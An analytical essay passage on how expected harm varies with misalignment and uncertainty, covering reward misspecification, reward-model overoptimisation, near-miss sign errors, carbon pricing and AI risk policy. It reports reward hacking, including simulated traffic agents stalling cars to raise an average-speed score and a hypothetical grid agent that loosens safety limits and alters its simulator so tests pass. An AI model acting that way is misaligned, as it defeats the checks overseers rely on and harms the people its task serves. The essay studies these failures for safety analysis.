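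Hägele and colleagues expect future failures to look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. If so, separate copies would fail more or less independently, and harm would be closer to linear in misalignment. But the models they tested, such as Claude Sonnet 4 and o4-mini, are far weaker than today's best.

### When small errors are cheap

The case for a convex curve is that the best choice is often like the top of a rounded hill, where a small step in any direction loses almost no height. An example from *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) illustrates this. A system recommends content, and people care about four things: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The total value is the sum of the four amounts. Because attention is limited, the squares of the amounts can't add up to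 more than 100.

The best mix has 5 of each, for a total value of 20. But well-being is much harder to measure than revenue, so designers may leave it out of the system's goal. A system that maximises the sum of only the items in its goal puts nothing into the others.

| Items in the goal | Angle from the true goal | Total value | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 0° | 20 | 0 |
| Three | 30° | 17.3 | 2.7 |
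| Two | 45° | 14.1 | 5.9 |
| One | 60° | 10 | 10 |

The successive omissions cost 2.7, 3.2 and 4.1, so the loss is convex in the number of missing values.

The angle is a measure of the error in a reward signal that Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) use in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*. It treats the true reward and the flawed one as arrows. They point the same way at 0°, have nothing to do with each other at 90°, and point in opposite directions at 180°. In the recommendation example, an angle of θ leaves a value of 20 cos θ, so

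loss = 20 × (1 − cos θ)

An error of 5° causes a loss of only 0.08. The loss curve is convex up to 90°, where the goal is unrelated to what people want, and concave beyond it. If the angle is certain to be 30°, the loss is 2.7, but if it is equally likely to be 0° or 60°, the expected loss is 5.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if a system with an incomplete goal settles into a final state, everything the goal leaves out ends up at its lowest possible level. They also show that in a world where any change, pushed far enough, becomes either impossible or undesirable, a single omission can cause arbitrarily large harm, provided that the omitted thing can fall far enough.

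The same model suggests two remedies. One is for the system to leave the things its goal omits as they are, so that improving its score also improves the world. The other is for people to keep updating the goal, which works if they can react before the system has made large changes. Small errors in the goal are therefore more likely to do little harm if people can still correct them.

### When one missing value ruins everything

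In the recommendation example, the total value is a sum, so more revenue can make up for less diversity. Suppose instead that people value the *product* of the four amounts. Leaving out one item then reduces its amount, and therefore the total value, to zero. Further omissions can't add to the loss, so the curve is concave.

Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in *Value is Fragile* (2009) that losing a single human value could destroy all the value of the future. One of his examples is boredom, the desire not to do the same thing over and over. An AI that had every human value except this one might find the single best experience and replay it forever. Another AI might produce the feeling of discovery without any discoveries, or discoveries with nobody conscious to enjoy them.

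He added that not every blow does so. The curve is still concave with that qualification. Suppose that human value has 100 parts, that each missing part has an 18% chance of being essential, and that losing any essential part loses everything. With k parts missing, the chance that nothing essential is gone is 0.82^k. If m is the share of parts missing, expected harm is very close to 1 − e^(−20m), the concave curve in the first table. Expected harm is 0.18 with one part missing, 0.86 with ten and 0.98 with twenty.

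A planner who believed this curve should, unusually, prefer a gamble on perfect alignment to reliable partial alignment. A method that aligns AI perfectly half the time and fails completely otherwise has an expected harm of 0.5, compared with 0.86 for a method that reliably gets 90% of human values right.

*On the fragility of values* gives a reason to doubt that all errors are so harmful. An AI that maximises the right values plus something extra may still produce a good world, so adding a goal may do far less harm than leaving one out. Another objection in the discussion there is that a thing can be plentiful even if nobody aims for it. The modern world produces a great deal of carbon dioxide, for example, though maximising it isn't anyone's goal. Some values may also matter only as means to others, in which case leaving them out does no harm.

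A more formal argument comes from Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*. They study AI systems that do whatever best achieves a fixed goal about outcomes. For such a system to be safe when it is very capable, the goal must contain at least this much information about what people want:

information ≥ (1/a) × D

Here, a is the chance that a capable AI could bring about a given outcome if it tried. This chance is tiny because an outcome is a whole future history. The goal therefore has to identify safe outcomes among whichever ones turn out to be reachable. D measures how much the value people want to keep exceeds that of a world rearranged for an arbitrary goal.

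Suppose today's world is worth 0.5, a world rearranged for an arbitrary goal is worth about 0.01, and a is one in a million. Keeping the full 0.5 then takes at least 2.3 million bits, and keeping half of it takes at least 0.9 million. So the theorem allows a goal to keep half the value with less than two-fifths of the information required to keep all of it. The theorem supports the view that a safe goal needs an enormous amount of information, but it doesn't prove that leaving out a little of that information loses nearly all the value.

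The proof also assumes that learning how good one outcome is reveals nothing about how good any other is. Marklund and colleagues extend the proof to groups of similar outcomes and argue that the requirement would still be too demanding to meet. But human preferences are far more patterned than that, and an AI could use those patterns to infer what its goal leaves out.

### Near misses

Harm might also rise and then fall as misalignment grows. Some people who worry about vast suffering in the future fear that an AI with almost the right values could be worse than one with unrelated values. An AI whose only goal is to make paperclips would be indifferent to suffering. But an AI with a perfect description of human values and one misplaced minus sign would minimise those values, making the world as bad as it could. In a milder version, people ask an AI to create happy minds, and a small error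 in its idea of happiness leads it to create miserable ones.

Marklund and colleagues' scale allows for such outcomes. Besides orthogonal value, they define a worst-case value, which a capable and malicious AI would achieve. They compare orthogonal value to the result of people cutting down a rainforest for its timber, and worst-case value to the result of people setting out to torture the animals in it. Both are catastrophic for the animals, but torture is much worse. If orthogonal value is set at 1 on the scale, the worst case could be far higher.

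In the first table, a near miss at m = 0.1 does five times as much harm as a wide one. Uncertainty lowers expected harm for someone who expects the near miss, because getting the goal exactly right and missing widely both do less harm. But for someone who expects m to be 0.2, even odds of 0.1 or 0.3 raise expected harm from 1 to 3.

A misplaced minus sign is a near miss when measured by the tiny change in the code, but measured as an angle it is 180°, the largest error possible. In the recommendation example, the loss keeps rising with the angle, from 20 at 90° to 40 at 180° (if the four amounts can be negative). Using the angle makes the curve simpler but doesn't help developers much, because they work on code and training data and can't set the angle directly. The case for this shape rests on thought experiments, so it supports guarding against sign errors more than it supports making forecasts.

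### Pursuing a flawed target harder

Many experiments keep the flaw in a reward signal fixed and vary how strongly an AI system optimises for that signal. At first, a higher score on the flawed reward usually comes with a better result on the true goal. With enough optimisation, the score may keep rising while the true result gets worse, which researchers call overoptimisation.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this in language models. They used a large reward model in place of human judges so that they could look up the "true" score of any answer. They labelled 100,000 pairs of answers with this model and trained smaller reward models on the labels to imitate it. They then optimised a language model's answers against these imperfect imitations and tracked the true score.

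They tried two methods. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and the researchers keep the one the imitation scores highest. In reinforcement learning, training changes the model itself so that it produces high-scoring answers more often.

To measure how far either method had gone, they used the KL divergence, which compares the final answers with those the model would have given at the start. For each final answer, take the logarithm of how many times more likely it has become, then average over all final answers. If every answer has become 20 times as likely, the KL divergence is about 3. For best-of-n, it is about 5.9 when n is 1,000. Gao and colleagues write d for its square root and fitted these curves to the true score, R:

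best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The number α measures how much optimisation helps at first, and β measures how quickly the flaw in the reward offsets that gain. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n curve using values of n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000.

If the loss is −R, its second derivative with respect to d is 2β for best-of-n and β/d for reinforcement learning. Both are positive, so the loss is convex in d, and uncertainty about d raises the expected loss. This holds even though some optimisation is useful and the loss therefore falls before it rises.

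The result for reinforcement learning changes if we measure optimisation by the KL divergence itself. Writing K for d², the second derivative of the loss with respect to K is

(2α − β log K)/(8K^(3/2))

This second derivative is positive until K reaches e^(2α/β) and negative after that. The true score returns to zero at the same K, so the loss becomes concave only once overoptimisation has removed the whole benefit of training. For best-of-n, the loss is convex in K throughout.

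For example, let α be 1 and β be 0.5. Under reinforcement learning, the true score peaks when K is about 7 and returns to zero when K is about 55. If K is certain to be 20, the true score is 1.12, but if K is equally likely to be 10 or 30, the expected score is lower, at 1.08. If K is certain to be 200, the true score is −4.59, but if K is equally likely to be 100 or 300, the expected score is slightly higher, at −4.45.

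The concave part may not be real. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that Gao and colleagues' reinforcement-learning curve also fits newer methods that learn from preferences without a separate reward model. But a quadratic in d fits those results about as well, and with a quadratic like the best-of-n curve, the loss never becomes concave in K. Gao and colleagues also warn that their models were too weak to manipulate a reward model on purpose, and that their curves may not hold for models that can.

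How much optimisation a reward signal can withstand depends on the data behind it. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, find that the gain in true score is roughly proportional to

√(min(log M, K))

where M is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model. The formula fits their experiments closely, with a 70-billion-parameter model as the judge. Further optimisation stops helping once K exceeds about log M, and beyond that point it risks making things worse. With 300,000 comparisons, the limit is about 12.6 (ignoring a constant for how widely each comparison applies). Doubling it would take 90 billion comparisons.

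Gao and colleagues' curves also show how the loss depends on the size of the flaw. β is a reasonable measure of the flaw because it gets smaller as the reward model gets larger. In best-of-n sampling, the loss from the flaw is βd², which is linear in β and convex in d. Uncertainty about β doesn't change the expected loss if d is known, but uncertainty about d raises it by β times the variance of d.

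### Sudden shifts

A smooth curve can hide abrupt changes in behaviour. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) tested nine flawed rewards in simulations of road traffic, a pandemic, insulin treatment and a video game. They made the AI agents more capable, mainly by giving them larger neural networks. With five of the rewards, the more capable agents got worse true scores, and in four of these cases the score dropped suddenly at some level of capability.

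In one traffic simulation, the true goal was a short average commute, but the reward was high average speed. Agents with small networks merged their cars onto the highway, which slowed other drivers a little. Agents with larger networks stopped their cars on the ramp and never merged. This raised the average speed because the highway traffic moved faster, but it left the people on the ramp stuck.

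The flaw in the reward was the same for the small and large networks, so the sudden drop shows a threshold in capability, not in misalignment. To study misalignment, Pan and colleagues measured the correlation between the flawed and true rewards. Agents didn't exploit the flaw where the correlation was very high, and they exploited it most where the correlation was negative. This fits a curve on which small errors do little harm. But agents also exploited some rewards that had a clear positive correlation with the true one, so a positive correlation doesn't guarantee safety.

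Karwowski and colleagues found a mechanism that also produces thresholds in misalignment. In the small simulated worlds they studied, the set of possible behaviours has corners, like a cut gem, and full optimisation drives the agent to one of them. A slightly wrong reward often leads to the same corner as the true reward and causes no loss. When the angle between the two rewards passes a critical value, the agent jumps to a different corner, causing a sudden loss. As with any threshold, the effect of uncertainty depends on which side of it the forecast lies.

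Karwowski and colleagues ran experiments with many sizes of error, and optimising harder eventually lowered the true reward in 19.3% of cases. They could prevent every such drop by stopping early if they knew an upper limit on the angle between the proxy and true rewards, but this gave up between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the kind of environment.

### Capability times misalignment

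A simple way to combine the two quantities is to say that harm equals capability times misalignment. A weak system with terrible goals then does little harm, and so does a powerful system with nearly perfect ones. This assumes units in which harm is proportional to each factor. If C is capability and M is misalignment, the formula for two uncertain steps in a chain gives

expected harm = E[C] × E[M] + Cov(C, M)

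So if the averages of C and M stay fixed, uncertainty changes expected harm only when C and M are correlated. Suppose C is equally likely to be 1 or 9, and M is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.9.

| How the two are related | Expected harm |
|---|---|
| C is 5 and M is 0.5 for certain | 2.5 |
| Uncertain and independent | 2.5 |
| Uncertain, both high or both low | 4.1 |
| Uncertain, one high when the other is low | 0.9 |

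If the two rise together, expected harm goes up by almost two-thirds, because a powerful system is then also the one with bad goals.

The product leaves out the benefits of AI. Marklund and colleagues prove that an AI with an imperfect goal can improve the world if its designers limit its capability by the right amount. They call this Goldilocks' Law. To illustrate how the benefits can turn into harm, they imagine a coding agent that manages an electricity grid and is rewarded for reducing outages. An incompetent agent would struggle to get any change accepted, but a very competent one might loosen the safety limits that trigger protective shutdowns, then alter the simulator so that its code still passes the tests.

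The evidence on whether misalignment rises with capability is mixed. Pan and colleagues found that larger networks often behaved worse, which suggests that it does if misalignment is measured by behaviour. If misalignment instead means the flaw in the reward, it was the same for every network, and only the harm increased. Someone who measures misalignment by bad behaviour and then multiplies it by capability may be counting capability twice.

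Gao and colleagues compared language models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. The KL divergence at which the true score peaked was almost the same in both, as was the gap between the flawed and true scores. That suggests little correlation between capability and misalignment, though they compared only two sizes. They also found that larger reward models were harder to exploit. If developers use the advances that make models more capable to build better reward models too, misalignment could fall as capability rises.

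Expected harm depends on how capability and misalignment correlate across possible futures, which can't be determined by comparing models of different sizes. If AI advances faster than expected, people will have less time for safety work, so high capability may come with high misalignment. Expected harm is then higher than an estimate based on the average of each. But if companies hold back powerful systems that fail safety tests, the most capable systems in use may be less misaligned than average, and expected harm is then lower than that estimate.

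## Whether higher expected harm calls for more precaution

Even when uncertainty raises expected harm, it may not justify more precaution. Someone deciding whether to cut emissions a little further, or to hold back an AI system a little longer, has to weigh the downsides of that extra step against the harm it prevents. The harm prevented depends on marginal damage, and uncertainty can raise expected damage without changing expected marginal damage.

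Suppose damage is T² and warming is m + Z. Policy controls m, and Z is a random amount, such as a natural fluctuation, that averages zero and has variance σ². Expected damage is then

E[T²] = m² + σ²

Uncertainty adds σ² to expected damage, and cutting emissions can't remove this extra damage because policy changes only m. Expected marginal damage is 2m, the same as if Z were always zero. A planner who learns that Z varies more than expected should budget for more damage but keep the same emissions target.

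If damage is T³, marginal damage is 3T², and its expected value is

E[3T²] = 3m² + 3σ²

Uncertainty makes each cut in emissions more valuable when the marginal damage curve is convex. This follows from applying Jensen's inequality to marginal damage instead of total damage. For a small spread, uncertainty raises expected marginal damage by about ½ × D‴(m) × σ², where m is mean warming, σ² is its variance, and D‴ is the third derivative of the damage function. D‴ is zero if damage is T² and 6 if damage is T³.

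Uncertainty can also multiply emissions instead of adding to warming. Let T = sE, where E is emissions and s is the uncertain warming per unit of emissions, with mean s̄ and variance σ². If damage is T², then

expected damage = (s̄² + σ²) × E²

expected marginal damage = 2 × (s̄² + σ²) × E

Both rise in the same proportion, even though the curve is only quadratic. If s turns out high, each tonne causes more warming and adds it to a higher temperature.

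The next table shows how much damage a policy prevents. If warming were certain to be 3 °C without the policy, the policy would lower it to 2.5 °C. When warming is uncertain, the policy lowers both possible temperatures by 0.5 °C in the third column and by a sixth in the last. All three damage curves are convex and give a loss of 2.6% of GDP at 3 °C.

| Damage curve | 3 °C for certain | 2 or 4 °C, both lowered by 0.5 °C | 2 or 4 °C, both lowered by a sixth |
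|---|---|---|---|
| 0.492 × T^1.5 | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| 0.284 × T² | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| 0.0947 × T³ | 1.08 | 1.22 | 1.44 |

*Expected damage prevented, in percent of GDP.*

Uncertainty raises expected damage on the first curve because the curve is convex. But it slightly lowers the benefit of a policy that reduces warming by the same amount in both outcomes, because the curve bends less as warming increases (its third derivative is negative).

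Some precautions remove a fixed share of the harm, whatever its size. A filter that stops a tenth of all AI-assisted cyberattacks, and so prevents a tenth of the losses, is worth a tenth of the expected harm. Higher expected harm is enough to justify paying more for such a precaution, regardless of the third derivative.

### Pricing carbon

The social cost of carbon is a marginal damage, the harm in money terms from emitting one more tonne. Economists recommend setting a carbon tax equal to it. In *Pricing Climate Risk*, Jensen and Traeger (2021) calculated how much uncertainty adds to this tax in a version of the DICE model with quadratic damages. They gave climate sensitivity a variance of 3 while keeping its average at 3 °C.

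Uncertainty raised the optimal carbon tax by 26%, or about $16 per tonne of carbon. Nearly all of the increase came from uncertainty about climate sensitivity, which multiplies the effect of emissions. Natural temperature fluctuations, whose effect is additive, contributed only about 24 cents. The convexity of damages contributed the most to the increase, while risk aversion contributed little.

The formula for T = sE would give an increase of a third with the same mean and variance. The model gives a smaller increase partly because future governments will cut emissions more if the climate turns out to be very sensitive. Those cuts reduce the harm from a tonne emitted today. When Jensen and Traeger left out this response, their formula gave an increase of $19 instead of $16.

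The results depend heavily on the damage curve. With cubic damages, scaled to match the quadratic curve at 2.5 °C, uncertainty raised the tax by 76%, or by 63% if the planner discounted the future less. With a quadratic curve that levels off before damages exceed total output, uncertainty raised the tax by 21%. The third derivative of that curve is negative, which lowers the tax, but the multiplying effect of climate sensitivity outweighs this.

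Jensen and Traeger also explain why uncertainty had no effect on the recommended policy in many earlier models. Those models combined quadratic damages, additive shocks and a risk-neutral planner. Changing any one of these assumptions could make uncertainty affect the policy.

van den Bremer and van der Ploeg (2021), in *The Risk-Adjusted Carbon Price*, derive an approximate formula that also covers uncertainty about economic growth and about the damage done at a given temperature. According to Jensen and Traeger, an earlier version of their model adds random shocks to temperature, but gives the shocks a long upper tail to imitate uncertainty about climate sensitivity. With convex damages, this tail raises the carbon price even though the shocks are additive.

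### When the benefits accelerate too

AI also brings benefits, which may accelerate with capability, as harm may. If B is the benefit and D the harm, more uncertainty about capability raises the expected net benefit where B − D is convex and lowers it where B − D is concave.

Suppose the benefit is 5C² and the harm is C³, where C is capability. If C is certain to be 1, the harm is 1 and the net payoff is 4. If C is equally likely to be 0 or 2, expected harm rises to 4, but the expected net payoff also rises, to 6. If C is instead certain to be 2, the net payoff is 12, and changing that to even odds of 1 or 3 lowers the expected net payoff to 11. The effect of uncertainty on the expected net payoff reverses at a capability of about 1.7, where harm starts to accelerate faster than the benefit.

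Uncertainty around a capability of 1 makes this AI more attractive overall but makes a further increase in capability less attractive. The marginal net payoff is 10C − 3C², which is 7 if C is certain to be 1 but averages 4 if C is equally likely to be 0 or 2. The higher expected payoff therefore doesn't by itself justify increasing capability. Uncertainty also quadruples the expected value of a filter that prevents a tenth of the harm without reducing the benefits.

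### How much extinction risk to accept

When benefits accelerate in dollars, well-being may not accelerate with them. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), the economist Charles Jones asks how much extinction risk people should accept for faster growth. The answer depends mainly on γ, the coefficient of relative risk aversion.

If γ is 1, well-being grows with the logarithm of consumption. SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, reports that people with these preferences would accept a one-in-three chance of killing everyone in exchange for a 50-fold rise in consumption. A simple sum gives almost the same figures. Suppose AI raises consumption by 10% a year but brings a 1% chance of extinction each year, and that people can stop using it at any time, which ends both the growth and the risk. Let the value of being alive be

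u = 6 + ln c

where c is consumption relative to today's, and extinction counts as zero. Each further year of AI adds 0.1 to u and puts 1% of u at risk. It is worth continuing until u reaches 10, which takes 40 years. By then consumption is 55 times as high, and the accumulated chance of extinction is 33%.

If γ is 2, the formula becomes u = 7 − 1/c. Now u never exceeds 7 however rich people become, so growth can add at most 1 to today's value of 6. People should stop after about four and a half years, when consumption is 57% higher and the accumulated risk is about 4%.

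These preferences also affect how people should value uncertain gains. Suppose AI will make people either 2 or 8 times as rich, with even odds, instead of 4 times as rich for certain. Average consumption is higher under the gamble, at 5 times today's level. But the gamble and the certain outcome are equally good if γ is 1, and the gamble is worse if γ is 2.

Jones finds an exception. If AI could halve death rates, even people with a γ of 3 would accept a risk of about 25%, because the benefit and the danger would both be measured in lives, and extra years of life don't lose value the way extra goods do.

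*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) considers reducing the risk rather than accepting it. US policymakers value a life at about $10 million, so removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per person. If the danger falls within the next two decades, spending 5% of GDP a year could be justified, depending on how much risk the spending removes. A large total risk doesn't justify a programme that barely reduces it. In most of the cases Jones modelled, spending at least 1% of GDP a year was worthwhile, even without counting future generations.

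### Waiting, stopping and reversing

So far, the planner has had to choose without learning anything more. In practice, people can often wait for evidence or change course later. This ability is called a real option, and it usually becomes more valuable as uncertainty grows. Freeman and colleagues showed that a wider forecast of warming can raise willingness to pay for prevention, but they left real options out of their analysis because including them would have made the model much more complicated.

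Suppose a new AI system will last ten years and is equally likely to bring a gain of 12 every year or a loss of 10 every year. A wider forecast puts the figures at a gain of 22 or a loss of 20. The average is a gain of 1 a year under both forecasts, and one year is enough to show whether the system brings a gain or a loss.

| Choice | Gain of 12 or loss of 10 | Gain of 22 or loss of 20 |
|---|---|---|
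| Start now, with no way to stop | 10 | 10 |
| Start now and stop after a year if it is harmful | 55 | 100 |
| Wait a year, learn the answer, then decide | 54 | 99 |

*Expected total payoff over ten years.*

Greater uncertainty doesn't change the value of an irreversible start, but it makes waiting and a reversible start much more valuable. Starting now is better than waiting if people can stop the system later, because by waiting they would only lose the first year's average gain. If they can't stop it, waiting is better, and its advantage grows from 44 to 89 as the forecast widens.

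The case for waiting assumes that people will learn the answer even if they don't use the system. If they can learn it only through use, they learn nothing from a year's delay, and the payoff of an irreversible start falls from 10 to 9. So irreversibility favours caution when delay brings useful information or time to prepare, but a decision's permanence is not enough by itself.

Precaution can be irreversible too. Pindyck's *What We Know and Don't Know about Climate Change* (2020) describes two opposing effects in climate policy. Carbon dioxide leaves the air at only about 0.25% to 0.5% a year, so even at the faster rate, half of today's emissions would remain after nearly 140 years. This favours early cuts. But money spent on replacing power plants can't be recovered if warming turns out to be mild, which favours waiting. Pindyck concludes that the net effect is ambiguous.

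Delaying AI can also do irreversible harm. If AI would have led to a cure for a disease, people who die of the disease during the delay can't be saved later. A planner therefore has to compare the irreversible harm from going ahead with that from waiting.

### The case for going slowly

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models an economy in which each sector can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may lead to a disaster, meaning it turns out to have very harmful uses. If a disaster comes, some sectors can't switch back. The longer society goes without a disaster, the less likely it seems that one is coming.

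When damages are large, a sector should adopt the new technology once

yearly gain from adopting > μ × λ × η × loss from being stuck

Here μ is the current probability that the technology is of the disastrous kind, λ is the yearly rate at which a disaster arrives if the technology is of that kind, and η is the chance that the sector can't switch back. The loss covers the lasting damage and the output that the old technology would have produced. If every sector could switch back immediately, η would be zero, and each sector should adopt the new technology as soon as it became more productive.

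The planner in this model is neutral towards risk, so the caution comes entirely from irreversibility. In Acemoglu and Lensman's example, there is initially a 20% chance that the new technology is disastrous. A disaster would take 20 years to arrive on average, half of the sectors using the technology would be stuck with it, and the damage would be one to five times their output. The old technology improves by 2% a year and the new one by 2.6%. Under these assumptions, the best policy takes about 40 years to reach full adoption.

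If the new technology improves by 3.8% a year instead, full adoption should take almost 60 years. Under the model's formula, adoption of the faster-improving technology should start earlier, after about 9 years instead of 18, but then spread much more slowly. After 40 years without a disaster, 30% of sectors should be using it, compared with 78% for the slower-improving one. Damage in the model is proportional to the technology's quality, so a technology that improves faster also does more harm if sectors can't stop using it. Faster growth also makes the distant future more important, so losing a few years of benefits matters relatively less.

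This reverses if damages are smaller than the new technology's output. Faster growth then calls for more adoption, though adoption should still be gradual. But uncertainty about the size of the damages does call for more precaution here, because any chance that they are large justifies a longer delay, even if the average is small.

Private companies in this model would adopt the technology too early because they ignore some of the harm to others. They may also adopt it in the wrong sectors first. For example, disinformation could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for a social media platform. Acemoglu and Lensman show that taxes set separately for each sector could correct this. Temporary bans in the most dangerous sectors would also help, though less precisely.

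Regulators would need estimates of the damage in each sector to set such rules. Carpenter and colleagues question whether anyone could produce such estimates for AI before the harm occurs. The model also requires the discount rate to exceed the technology's growth rate, so with the 4% discount rate in the example, it doesn't apply to AI that makes the economy grow by 10% a year.

### The case for trying and correcting

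In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, society learns about the danger at the same speed whether every sector uses the technology or none does. They defend this assumption by arguing that people can recognise many misuses before a technology is widespread. But if people learn mainly from use, waiting is much less valuable.

Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence* summarises the economist Joshua Gans's argument that some harms of AI, such as the replacement of workers, are hard to assess until companies deploy it. Slowing deployment would then delay the evidence along with the benefits. His argument depends on the harm being reversible, because learning about a harm is much less useful if nobody can undo it.

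Precaution can also discourage useful work. Gans (2024) cites a study by Galasso and Luo, who found that patenting of medical implants fell by 35% after it became possible that product liability would be extended. The study covers implants, not AI, and fewer patents don't prove that patients were worse off, but it shows that legal uncertainty can discourage innovation.

Acemoglu and Lensman accept that early adoption may help people learn to use a technology safely, which could justify experiments in a few sectors, but they note that early adoption may also increase the risk. A small trial is most useful when failures are common enough to show up and limited enough to repair. For example, a company can test an AI system on a few customers' refunds and repay anyone who loses money as a result.

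Rare failures are harder to find this way. A system with a 0.3% chance of failing badly in each deployment would get through 1,000 independent deployments without an incident about 5% of the time. If the failure is human extinction, nobody can correct it afterwards, so the evidence has to come from something other than the failure.
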